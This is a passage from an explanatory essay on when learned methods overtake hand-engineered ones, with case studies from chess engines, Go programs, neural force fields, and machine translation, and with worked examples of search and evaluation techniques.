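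Neural chess programs can beat traditional ones on modern hardware, but hippke found that they did worse than traditional programs on slow machines. Leela Chess Zero, an open program in the style of AlphaZero, played at about 3000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium from the 1990s. Stockfish 8, a traditional program, reached the same level with about half the compute. Some older machines may be unable to run a large network. These results fit the model, in which the learned method overtakes the engineered one as compute grows. However, a much smaller network later made learned evaluation practical on ordinary processors.

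However, the evidence for a crossing is thin. In a July 2021 follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke measured the speed of old computers by how many positions Stockfish could search per second, instead of the general processor ratings used in the first post. The date at which a home computer running Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov moved from 1994 to 1997. In the follow-up's data, a Pentium III from 1999 runs Stockfish about 20 times faster than a Pentium from 1995, so three years of hardware progress in that period increased speed by much more than a factor of two, which was Leela's whole deficit. Since hippke didn't measure Leela again, the deficit could be larger than reported, or it might not exist.

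The incumbent also kept improving. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke found that the 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version. Software improvements were therefore equivalent to five doublings of compute in eight years, while good home processors became eight times faster, or three doublings. A forecast that assumed Stockfish would stay at its 2013 level would have been badly wrong. But not all of the gain came from hand-engineering, because the newer version hippke tested was Stockfish 13, and Stockfish has used a neural network in its evaluation since version 12.

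### Force fields, where built-in symmetry pays more with scale

To simulate a molecule, chemists need its energy and the force on each atom. Accurate quantum calculations of these are slow, so researchers train neural networks to approximate the results. If the molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces rotate with it. A designer can build this symmetry into the network or let the network learn it from examples.

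The usual expectation is that a better architecture lowers b and leaves a alone, in which case the curves never cross. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found otherwise. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular samples and fitted the lowest error at each level of compute, measured in petaFLOPs (10^15 operations):

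| Network | How it treats geometry | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | Raw positions, no built-in rotational symmetry | 0.928 | 0.142 |
| MC-EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.775 | 0.173 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change | 0.488 | 0.255 |
| eSEN | More detailed geometric quantities that rotate with the molecule | 0.703 | 0.403 |

The crossing formula puts eSEN ahead of the unconstrained MPNN from about 0.35 petaFLOPs, which is very little compute. On the fitted curves, eSEN's error is 24% lower than the MPNN's at 1 petaFLOP and 58% lower at 10 petaFLOPs. GemNet-OC has lower error than eSEN at low compute, but their curves cross at about 12 petaFLOPs. In this field, the network with more built-in knowledge has the larger exponent, so more compute would only increase its lead.

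Ngo and Ravanbakhsh checked several ways the unconstrained network, the MPNN, might catch up. Measuring training time instead of operations did not change the ranking, even though symmetric networks often use graphics processors less efficiently. Penalising the MPNN for breaking the symmetry left its compute exponent unchanged and made training take six times as much compute. Averaging its predictions over rotated copies of a molecule helped only slightly. The difference in exponents also persisted on a more varied set of molecules.

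These results are in tension with the bitter lesson, but the experiments were small. The largest eSEN had 3.7 million parameters and the largest MPNN 79 million, because each model had to fit on a single graphics processor. The researchers tuned the other three designs themselves but took eSEN's settings from earlier work, and they set the error floor to about zero. An ordinary transformer given raw coordinates barely learned, which may reflect unstable training more than a limit of the design. The researchers also cite work by Brehmer and colleagues on a different task, where networks without built-in symmetry matched those with it when trained on rotated examples with enough compute.

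Molecules may differ from images because rotational symmetry is exactly true of an isolated molecule, whereas the idea that neighbouring pixels matter most is only a good rule of thumb. Only the second assumption can restrict a network at large scale. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a wider review of systems that process structured data as text, similarly found across 186 papers that researchers in several fields had put structural components back after trying to do without them.

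### How far ahead a fitted curve can see

Extrapolation can be quite accurate when the formula is right and the target is near. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to training runs that used little compute, then tested how well they predicted the runs that used the most. The best general formula missed by 0.6% on average, while the widely used Chinchilla formula missed by up to 3.5%, depending on the balance between model size and data. In the worked example, misjudging one method's error by 3.5% near the crossing would move C* by only half a doubling.

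Errors in the slope distort the estimate far more. Suppose researchers measure the learned method in the example after 8 and 12 doublings, and the second reading is 10% too high because they trained that model badly. The line through those two points crosses the incumbent's after 26 doublings instead of 20. Measuring at more budgets helps, but the budgets seldom span a wide range. *ArchSpace* (2026), a system for comparing language-model designs, fits its curves at five budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. That hundredfold range is less than seven doublings, while the crossing in the example is 20 doublings away.

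A curve may also change shape beyond the last measurement. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites evidence that learning curves can bend or break, and a 2023 study by Tay and colleagues in which the ranking of language-model designs changed with scale. Hippke's chess data show a clear bend. Between about 4,000 and 34,000 positions per move, Stockfish 8 gained an average of 271 Elo with each doubling. Extending that line for nine more doublings would predict a rating of about 5150, but the program reached only 3302, and the last doubling added 14 points.

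## Chess and Go: from hand-written evaluation to learned evaluation

Stockfish 8 gained very little from its last doublings of search, but a program at that stage can still improve by evaluating positions more accurately. Its **evaluation function** assigns each position a number. Programmers wrote good evaluation functions for chess by hand for decades, but they never managed to write a good one for Go.

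### Searching with a three-term evaluation

Take an evaluation with only three terms, scored from White's side:

score = M + 0.05 × V + 0.3 × S

M is White's lead in material, counted in pawns. V is how many more legal moves White has than Black, and S is how many more pawns shelter White's king than Black's. Suppose White can either capture an undefended pawn or castle, Black has two sensible replies to each move, and the program searches no further than those replies.

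| White's move | Black's reply | M | V | S | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Quiet defence | 1 | −4 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Capture | Attack on the king | 1 | −14 | −3 | −0.6 |
| Castle | Quiet defence | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Castle | Attack on the king | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |

The program assumes that Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, a rule known as minimax. Capturing the pawn then scores −0.6 and castling scores 0.4, so the program castles. If it counted only material, it would capture the pawn.

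The program can also skip some of the work. If it examines castling first, it establishes that White can get at least 0.4. Once it finds that the attack limits the capture to −0.6, it can reject the capture without examining the quiet defence. Chess programmers call this alpha-beta pruning. With 30 legal moves per turn and the best moves examined first, searching d half-moves ahead takes roughly 30^(d/2) positions instead of 30^d, so the program can search about twice as far ahead in the same time.

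Deeper search can make up for a cruder evaluation, but a slower evaluation leaves less time for search. If the evaluation takes 30 times as long, the program searches about two half-moves less deeply, assuming perfect pruning. Each new term therefore has to improve the program's play more than the lost depth weakens it.

### Why programmers could evaluate chess but not Go

Material is a good first guess in chess because the side with more of it usually wins, but it misleads in the middle of an exchange. A player whose queen has just taken a defended pawn is a pawn ahead, though the queen is about to be captured. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how Stockfish dealt with this before it had a neural network. Stockfish played out captures and checks until the position was quiet, then added up weighted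 features such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. People chose the features and set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

Go has no comparable first guess. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory, and they remove any enemy stones they completely enclose. All stones are alike, and a player can be far behind without having lost one. A player's prospects depend on which groups of stones will survive, and a single stone can decide the fate of a large group many moves later. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that these sharp reversals and the roughly 10^170 possible positions had led many researchers to conclude that nobody could write or learn an evaluation function for Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) likewise says that no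 scientist found heuristics that worked.

The size of the board made Go harder still, since the first four stones can be placed in about 16.7 billion ways. The first Go program, which Albert Zobrist wrote in 1968, already had a hand-written evaluation that estimated territory from the influence of stones on the points around them, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. Almost 30 years later, programs were still very weak. Late in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, three strong young players from Taiwan each gave the leading program, Handtalk, an 11-stone handicap. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* records that one of them still won.

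### Deep Blue and its successors

Deep Blue had a great deal of hand-written chess knowledge as well as speed. It ran on 30 linked computers, each with 16 custom chess chips, and searched an average of 200 million positions a second. In their slides for Hot Chips, a processor conference, its designers ranked chip speed below fitting everything on one chip. They wanted the chip to contain every evaluation term in the chess books, plus terms for every known weakness of computer players, and they left room to attach more hardware if new weaknesses appeared.

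Hand-engineering kept improving chess programs after 1997. In 2009, Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament with a performance rating of 2898, a grandmaster-level result. Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers* puts its speed at under 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's. Better pruning and evaluation had replaced most of the brute-force search.

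The improvement was also steady. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the top rating on the Swedish computer chess list between 1984 and 2018, and the largest irregularity it reports is a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress. That year, the list's testers introduced faster computers and a new version of the program Rybka at about the same time. Engineered methods in chess therefore didn't appear to have reached a plateau.

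### AlphaZero and Leela

AlphaZero replaced both the hand-written evaluation and the hand-written rules for choosing which moves to search. Its network takes a position and outputs a list p of probabilities for the legal moves and a value v, the expected result from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search repeatedly follows a line of moves from the current position, favouring moves that have a high probability, have led to good values, or have had few visits. When the search ends, the visit counts give a new list of move probabilities, π.

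The new list is usually better than p because it takes account of what happened further down each line. AlphaZero plays a game against itself using π, records the result z, and adjusts the network to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty on large parameters

The first part shrinks when the network predicts the result better. If it predicted 0.2 and won, that part is 0.64. The sum shrinks when the network's move probabilities get closer to those the search produced. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which supplies better targets for the next round.

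Silver and colleagues generated the games on 5,000 of Google's specialised TPU chips and trained the network on another 64. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, the fully trained program won 28 games and drew the other 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. Under the earlier assumptions, it therefore searched about four half-moves less deeply, but its network evaluated positions well enough to more than make up for this.

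AlphaZero's match against Stockfish was strong evidence that learned evaluation could work in chess, but weaker evidence that it had overtaken hand-written evaluation. DeepMind chose the conditions, and AlphaZero ran on four TPUs while Stockfish ran on 64 CPU threads, so there is no clear way to define a match on equal hardware. DeepMind also used the version of Stockfish that had won a championship the year before.

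Public contests provide better evidence because they included Leela Chess Zero, the open program built on AlphaZero's method. In the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) final that ended in February 2019, Stockfish beat Leela by ten wins to nine, with 81 draws. Leela won TCEC Season 17 in 2020 and beat Stockfish 106–94 in another event that year, as Doggers reported in *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*. Stockfish, still using its hand-written evaluation, then won the Season 18 final 53.5–46.5 in mid-2020, according to *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*. More than two years after AlphaZero, the two approaches were about equally strong.

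### How NNUE avoids repeating its work

AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters and applies most of them at each of the 64 squares, so one evaluation takes more than a billion multiplications. Graphics processors and TPUs are well suited to this work, but it is too slow for a program that needs to check millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor. NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network", is small enough for such a program. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Yu Nasu designed it and published it in 2018 for shogi, or Japanese chess.

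Each of the network's inputs records whether a statement such as "White's king is on g1 and a white pawn is on e2" is true. The king can be on any of 64 squares, and the other piece can be any of 10 kinds (five for each colour) on any of 64 squares, so there are 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 statements about White's king and the same number about Black's. At most 30 statements in each set can be true at once, because there are only 30 pieces besides the kings.

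Every fact has its own row of 256 learned numbers. To evaluate a position from scratch, the program adds up the rows for all the true facts about White's king, plus a fixed starting row, and does the same for Black's. The two totals, 256 numbers each, form the accumulator. After an ordinary move the program doesn't need to add everything up again. If White plays a pawn from e2 to e4, it does the following:

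1. It subtracts the row for "White's king on g1, white pawn on e2" from the White total.
2. It adds the row for "White's king on g1, white pawn on e4".
3. It makes the same two changes to the Black total, using the rows that go with the black king's square.
4. It passes all 512 numbers through three small layers, which reduce them to 32 numbers, then 32 again, then a single score.
5. When the search takes the move back, it restores the previous totals.

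Suppose the White total has two numbers instead of 256 and is currently (12, −7). The pawn on e2 contributes (3, 1), and a pawn on e4 would contribute (5, −2). Moving the pawn from e2 to e4 changes the total to (12 − 3 + 5, −7 − 1 − 2), or (14, −10). A capture needs one more subtraction, for the captured piece. A king move takes more computation because it changes every fact about that king, so the program has to rebuild that king's total from the beginning, as a post in the forum thread *Don't understand NNUE* explains.

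With all 30 other pieces on the board, building both totals takes 30 × 256 × 2 = 15,360 additions, while updating them after a pawn move takes 1,024 additions and subtractions. The small layers need another 17,440 multiplications, but they use whole numbers short enough that a processor can do dozens of these multiplications with one instruction. The network can therefore hold more than ten million learned numbers in its first layer and look up only the few it needs for each move.

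NNUE draws heavily on older chess programming. In the same thread, H. G. Muller points out that its first layer amounts to a set of piece-square tables, which give each piece a value for each square, with a separate table for each king position. Programmers had long used tables like these and updated them move by move. NNUE learns 256 values for each entry and adds layers that combine them.

### Stockfish changes its evaluation

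The Stockfish project merged NNUE into its code on 6 August 2020. In 60,000 fast games on a single thread, Stockfish scored 93 Elo higher with the network than with the hand-written evaluation, give or take about two points. In 40,000 games with eight threads and twice the time, it scored 89 higher. Some recent major releases have gained up to 44 to 50 points each over their predecessors, so the switch gained about as much as two of those releases. That is a big improvement for one change, but much smaller than the gap between a hand-written Go program and AlphaGo.

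The developers trained the first network on scores that Stockfish had given to millions of positions after a moderately deep search. Those scores came from the hand-written evaluation but also took account of what would happen several moves later. The network learned to predict these scores from the position alone, which is how it could surpass the hand-written evaluation.

Later in August the developers began using both evaluations in the same program. The network judged most positions, while the old formula, which was faster but less accurate, judged those nearly decided by a large difference in material. They otherwise stopped developing the old code. In July 2023 they deleted it, although it made up about a quarter of Stockfish. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their explanation that they had hoped the old code would supply ideas for the network or the search,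 but it had not. Deleting it lowered Stockfish's rating by 2.35 Elo, plus or minus 1.1, over 100,000 games, and by about 1.7 in each of two further tests.

Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first version without the hand-written evaluation, although some wikis say it was version 16. Version 16 still included the old evaluation as an option, and the tester Stefan Pohl ran it that way in March 2025. *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE* (Pohl, 2025) reports that it scored 295 points lower than the same program with its network. Another forum member, Jörg Oster, objected that the comparison was unfair to the old evaluation because the developers had spent three years adjusting the search to suit the network. He is right that the 295 points don't measure the value of the evaluation alone, but they do show how far the whole program had moved away from depending on hand-written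 judgement.

The lead date for Stockfish's evaluation is therefore August 2020, and the hybrid phase lasted until July 2023. A list of championship winners would not show either date. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists Stockfish as the winner of every season from the 18th to the 29th, and only the first of those wins came before it adopted NNUE. The winning margin also barely changed at first. Stockfish beat Leela by seven points in the last final before NNUE and by nine in the next, though Leela had also been improving.

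Stockfish's network has learned weights, but developers still choose its inputs, and they are once again picking out relationships that they think matter in chess. Version 16.1 added a second, smaller network to evaluate nearly decided positions. Stockfish 18 added inputs for which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19, the newest major release, added inputs for pairs of pawns and removed the small network and redundant threat inputs.

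Stockfish's developers now train its network on evaluations from its rival, Leela. For Stockfish 19, they used hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network. This transfers knowledge that Leela learned from self-play to a small network, which Stockfish can run far more often than a larger one.

This combination leads in 2026. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Computer Chess Rating Lists ratings from 19 April of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. The 208-point gap means an expected score of about 77% for Stockfish, though Leela's strength depends heavily on its graphics hardware. In the TCEC final that ended the same month, Stockfish beat a newcomer, Reckless, 59 points to 41.

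### Chess without search

If a network's evaluation were accurate enough, a program could play whichever move the network rated highest. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how close a network could come to this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They used Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on the resulting 15 billion scores. The network rates each legal move and plays the one with the highest rating, without searching through any replies.

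Against people on the site Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs on the same site, it was rated only 2299. Ratings depend on who the opponents are, so a comparison with other programs needs games among the programs themselves. Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament for this, with these ratings:

| Program | Without search | With search |
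|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2418 | 2858 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's scores | 2299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | not tested | 2935 |

The figures without search use each program's value network, which did better than its move probabilities. Search added 478 points to AlphaZero's rating and 440 to Leela's, with only 400 simulated lines per move. The transformer also stayed well below Stockfish, the engine it was trained to imitate, and Ruoss and colleagues think that closing the gap may take something other than a larger network.

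Leela's networks have since become transformers too. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one that plays at grandmaster level from its move probabilities alone, although the paper's own match was a 5–0 win over one player rated above 2100. Programs now hardly need search to beat people, but all the top chess programs still use it, and Stockfish's developers continue to refine theirs by hand.

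### Go before AlphaGo

Go programs made their first big advance by doing without an evaluation function. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, evaluates a position by playing the game out to the end many times with more or less random moves. A finished game of Go is easy to score. If Black wins 560 of 1,000 such games, called playouts, the program estimates Black's chance of winning at 56%.

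Spreading the playouts evenly over all moves would waste most of them, so the program picks the next move to test with a formula such as

priority = wins / n + c × √(ln N / n)

N is the total number of playouts so far, n is the number that began with this move, and c sets how much the program explores. With c = 0.7 and N = 1,000, a move that won 55% of 600 playouts has a priority of 0.55 + 0.08 = 0.63. A move that won 48% of only 50 playouts has a priority of 0.48 + 0.26 = 0.74, so the program tries it next. As results come in, the program concentrates on the moves that do well and builds a search tree beneath them.

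Random playouts give wrong results when a group of stones has only one saving move. If there are 100 legal moves, a random player finds the right one 1% of the time, and the group nearly always dies. Programmers therefore added knowledge to steer the search and the playouts. Some of this knowledge was already learned from data, as in Crazy Stone, one of the strongest programs, which extracted common patterns from expert games and fitted a weight to each. Other fields also moved from written rules to fitted features.

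These programs reached the level of strong amateurs, and then progress slowed. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the rating trend and predicted superhuman Go within four years. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay written just before AlphaGo's March 2016 match with Lee Sedol, Brundage notes that this prediction was off by only about a year. He adds that anyone extending the trend again in 2015 would probably have predicted a later date because of the slowdown.

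Researchers had tried neural networks on Go since the 1990s with modest success. In late 2014, two groups got much better results by training deep convolutional networks to predict the moves of human players. The networks in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) predicted up to 44% of moves correctly. Maddison and colleagues, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games, reached 55%, compared with 35% and 39% for some of the strongest existing programs. One member of their team, a strong amateur player, predicted about 52%.

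Maddison and colleagues also let each network play without any search against GnuGo, a traditional program, and found that a modest gain in accuracy meant a huge gain in strength:

| Network | Moves predicted correctly | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% |

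But GnuGo was a weak baseline. Against Pachi, a Monte Carlo program, the best network won 47% of games when Pachi had 10,000 playouts per move, but only 11% when it had 100,000. Learned networks therefore did not overtake Monte Carlo programs in 2014. Combining the two methods gave a more informative result. With a tree search of 100,000 playouts per move, the network beat the same network without search in 87% of games, a gain of about 325 Elo.

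AlphaGo combined them more thoroughly. It used policy networks to choose which moves to search and value networks as the evaluation function that researchers had thought impossible (Silver, Huang et al., 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). The program learned first from human games and then from playing itself, and it kept some hand-crafted features in its search. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, though he won two of five faster informal games. It beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017.

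AlphaGo Zero, published later in 2017, dropped the human games and the hand-crafted features. It started from random play and used a single network to suggest moves and evaluate positions (World Economic Forum, 2017). AlphaZero applied a more general version of the same method to chess and shogi. KataGo, an open program from 2019, made learning by self-play feasible for people without DeepMind's resources, and it too relies on tree search.

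### How much of AlphaGo's jump came from hardware

The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Brundage couldn't find an earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, and the only one that definitely used graphics processors, Facebook's Darkfmcts3, had 64. The smallest AlphaGo in DeepMind's tests had 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor. It was rated around 2200, which Brundage describes as only slightly above the best earlier programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, and possibly no better than Zen's newest version. The largest was rated well over 3000, so more hardware alone took the same program from amateur to professional strength.

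The older programs might not have gained as much from the same machines, so hardware may not explain the whole jump. Maddison and colleagues' results allow a rough check. Giving Pachi ten times as many playouts raised its strength against their network by about 345 Elo, and the same increase added about 130 to another Monte Carlo program, Fuego. The largest AlphaGo had 40 times as many ordinary processors as the smallest. At those rates, 40 times as much search would have added roughly 210 to 550 points to an older program. Starting from 2200, it would have reached about 2400 to 2750, still at least 250 points behind the largest AlphaGo.

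On this estimate, hardware explains between a quarter and two thirds of a lead of about 800 points. The range is wide because it rests on two programs and a few hundred games at most. The estimate favors the older programs because it assumes that every extra processor is fully useful and that the gains don't shrink as programs get stronger. It also leaves out the graphics processors, which the older programs couldn't use. An equal-hardware comparison partly hides the advantage of a method that can use new hardware to play better.

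Brundage notes that AlphaGo without its tree search was already stronger than all existing programs with theirs. AlphaGo Zero later played on one machine with four TPUs. After eight hours of training, AlphaZero, also playing on a single machine, overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. DeepMind no longer needed a large cluster during play, but only because it had used far more compute beforehand, with thousands of TPUs generating practice games.

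The jump also looks smaller if AlphaGo is compared with the programs that came just before its victory became public. Facebook's program had gained two or three amateur ranks in a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan, near the top of the amateur scale, in January 2016. AlphaGo, which had a team of 15 to 20 people and Google's computers, was well ahead of both programs, but they had already added neural networks too.

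### Why Go changed first and chess changed from inside

The decisive part of the change in Go took 15 months, from the first strong move-predicting networks to the defeat of Lee Sedol. A program that used no human games appeared less than three years after those networks. In chess, almost three years passed between AlphaZero and NNUE, and another three before the leading program dropped its hand-written evaluation. That program kept its name and its search throughout.

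The games suit neural networks to different degrees, but this can't be the main explanation. Silver and colleagues point out that the rules of Go are the same all over the board, depend on neighbouring points, and don't change when the board is rotated or reflected, all of which a convolutional network can exploit. In chess, pawns move in one direction only, castling differs on the two sides, and a queen can cross the whole board in a move. Yet AlphaZero used the same kind of network for both games and was beating Stockfish within hours. In Go, it made no use of rotations and reflections but still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that did, by 60 games to 40.

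The strength of the existing method probably mattered more. A learned evaluation for Go only had to beat random playouts guided by patterns, while one for chess had to beat hand-written formulas tuned over decades. It also had to avoid slowing the search too much, because missing a tactic by one half-move can lose the game at once. A large network judged positions better, but the program could not search as deeply. Learned evaluation became clearly better only when NNUE made it almost as fast to compute as the formula it replaced.

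Shogi supports this explanation. It has a larger board than chess, and captured pieces return to play for the other side, but its best programs, like those in chess, combined a fast alpha-beta search with a specialised evaluation. AlphaZero beat the champion program, Elmo, in 90 games out of 100. Yet shogi programmers then developed NNUE, a small network that they put inside the kind of search they already had, and chess programmers later did the same.

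Draws also made the change in chess look smaller than it was. When two very strong programs play, most games are drawn even if one program evaluates positions better, and this narrows the gap between their ratings. Go has no draws under the rules DeepMind used, so an equal improvement in evaluation produces more wins and a larger rating gain.

The design of chess programs also made their transition easier. Stockfish's search needs only a function that takes a position and returns a number, so the developers could replace that function and keep the rest of the program. They could then test the new function in tens of thousands of games before deciding whether to adopt it. Go developers could also add networks to their existing programs, as Zen's did, but they had little time to do so before DeepMind introduced a stronger program and used far more hardware.

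## Finding which input set the date: compute, data or a new algorithm

The Go programs of 2014 needed deep networks, a large archive of human games and enough compute to train on it. If one of these inputs was missing until shortly before a crossover, its arrival probably explains the date. Forecasters would like to know which input usually arrives last, because compute grows fairly predictably and people can decide to collect data, but a new algorithm may never be found.

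The procedure starts with a list of what the winning system needed and when each item became available. The last item to become available is the likely trigger. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* applies similar reasoning to a series of well-known advances. For example, in 2015 DeepMind announced a program that matched people at 29 Atari games. It used a variant of a 23-year-old algorithm, but the collection of games it trained on had been available for only two years. On average, the advances came about 18 years after the key algorithm and less than three years after the key dataset, so the essay suggests that datasets may have been the limiting factor.

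Those averages are weak evidence. They leave out compute, and they depend on which algorithm is counted as the key one. For example, DeepMind used a variant of the old algorithm, and measuring from the variant's date would shorten the gap. Researchers also often use a dataset to test whether they have made an advance. A short gap could therefore mean that the dataset made the advance possible, or only that it gave researchers a way to demonstrate it.

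A better test changes one input at a time. If the new algorithm beats the incumbent with old data and hardware, data and compute did not set the date. If the old algorithm matches the new one when given the new data and hardware, the new algorithm did not set it. If the new algorithm wins only with the new data and hardware, both were necessary, and whichever arrived later set the date.

### How much text neural translation needs

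Machine translation has unusually good evidence for this test. The older, phrase-based systems learn a table of phrases and their likely translations from parallel text (the same sentences in two languages). They also use a language model, which estimates how natural a sentence sounds and can learn from text in one language. Although these systems learn much from data, they are the engineered side of this comparison because people designed their components and how they fit together. A neural system learns the whole mapping from sentence to sentence.

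Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained neural and phrase-based systems to translate English into Spanish, using the standard toolkits Nematus and Moses respectively. They started with 385.7 million English words paired with Spanish translations, and repeatedly halved the collection until about 0.4 million words remained. They also built phrase-based systems with a bigger language model, trained on two billion words of extra Spanish text. They scored the systems in BLEU, which measures how closely the output overlaps with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

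| Parallel text (million English words) | Neural | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with extra Spanish text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 21.8 |
| 3.0 | 14.7 | 21.2 | 26.2 |
| 12.1 | 22.4 | 23.5 | 27.9 |
| 24.1 | 25.7 | 24.7 | 28.6 |
| 96.4 | 29.2 | 26.9 | 29.6 |
| 192.9 | 30.3 | 27.8 | 30.1 |
| 385.7 | 31.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

Each doubling of the parallel text raised the neural score by about 3 points on average and the phrase-based score by 1.2. Koehn and Knowles put the point where the neural system overtakes the phrase-based one at about 15 million words. Linear interpolation between the neighbouring points, on a logarithmic scale of corpus size, gives 17 million. If the phrase-based system may also use extra Spanish text that the neural system did not get, the same calculation gives about 150 million words, roughly nine times as many.

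When trained on 0.4 million words, the neural system produced fluent Spanish that had nothing to do with the input. It translated a phrase about a Republican strategy to counter Obama's re-election as one about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. This failure might suggest that neural translation had to wait until enough parallel text existed.

For English and Spanish, the dates don't fit that conclusion, because the data was available before the network design. The text came from a 2013 translation contest and was about 25 times what the neural system needed to outperform the ordinary phrase-based one. Koehn and Knowles credit the design they used, an encoder-decoder with attention, to a 2015 paper by Bahdanau and colleagues. Attention lets the network weigh different words of the source sentence as it writes each word of the translation. Earlier encoder-decoders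 could not translate long sentences properly.

### What better tuning did to the crossing

Even the figure of 15 million words depended on how researchers set up the network. Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, pointed out that the earlier neural systems used settings typical of large collections, regardless of how much text they were trained on. They repeated the comparison on German-to-English translations of TED talks, using collections that ranged from 5,000 sentence pairs (100,000 English words) to 159,000 pairs (3.2 million words). One neural system mostly followed Koehn and Knowles's settings. They tuned the other for the smallest collection and kept those settings at every size.

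| English words | Phrase-based | Neural, earlier settings | Neural, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 16.0 | 0 | 16.6 |
| 400,000 | 20.5 | 1.8 | 24.4 |
| 810,000 | 23.0 | 11.6 | 28.7 |
| 3.2 million | 26.6 | 25.7 | 32.8 |

The tuned network beat the phrase-based system at every size. At 100,000 words its lead was only 0.6 points, though that is more than twice the standard deviation between training runs. By 400,000 words it led by almost four points. The amount of data the network needed to overtake the phrase-based system had fallen from about 15 million words to 100,000 or fewer, a factor of at least 150. The differences in language and kind of text between the two studies probably don't explain the change, because the network with the earlier settings still lost to the phrase-based system at 3.2 million words, as Koehn and Knowles's results would predict. The tuned network also won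 on a small Korean-to-English collection, by 10.4 points to 6.6.

With 100,000 words of training text, general improvements raised the neural system's score from 0 to 7.2. One of them was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. Cutting the vocabulary from about 14,000 word fragments to 2,000 raised the score to 12.1, because fragments that occur only a few times are hard to learn. Most of the remaining gain came from much heavier dropout. Some of these techniques were recent, but a smaller vocabulary needed no new invention. The blog Machine Translation Weekly calls reusing large-data settings on small datasets "a kind of methodological bug".

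In this experiment, the new settings beat the incumbent with the smallest collection of text, while the earlier settings did not beat it even with 32 times as much. Anyone who claims that data determined the date of a crossover therefore has to say which version of the algorithm needed that much data. A learning curve from an untuned challenger can make the data requirement look far larger than it is. But Sennrich and Zhang did not give either system extra one-language text, so their results don't show how far the 150-million-word crossing would move with it.

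Enough compute was also available by 2016. *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment* (2016) compared the two methods on 30 translation directions, using United Nations documents. The neural system was comparable or better in 29, after eight days of training on one consumer graphics card, or 16 days for directions involving English. A card ten times slower would have needed 80 or 160 days, which is inconvenient but possible. For languages with plenty of parallel text, the new network design was the most likely trigger. This is an inference from the dates, since none of these studies ran a 2015 network on 2010 hardware.

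The date when a collection of text appears can also mislead, because statistical and neural translation systems don't tolerate noise equally well. *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (2018) found that adding an equal amount of messy web text to clean training data improved a statistical system by 1.2 BLEU, but that noise generally harmed neural systems more. A collection can therefore be usable for statistical systems years before anyone has cleaned it well enough for neural ones.

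### Rerunning a network from 1989

AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, was a convolutional network trained by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error. Convolutional networks trained this way date from 1989. AlexNet ran on graphics processors, which researchers began using for neural networks in the 2000s, and was trained on the contest's 1.2 million labelled photographs, available from 2010. It also used dropout, which its developers' group first described in 2012. Dropout came last, but few people would accept on that basis alone that it was the trigger.

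The losing teams had the same photographs and stayed above 25% error, so the photographs alone did not produce the drop.

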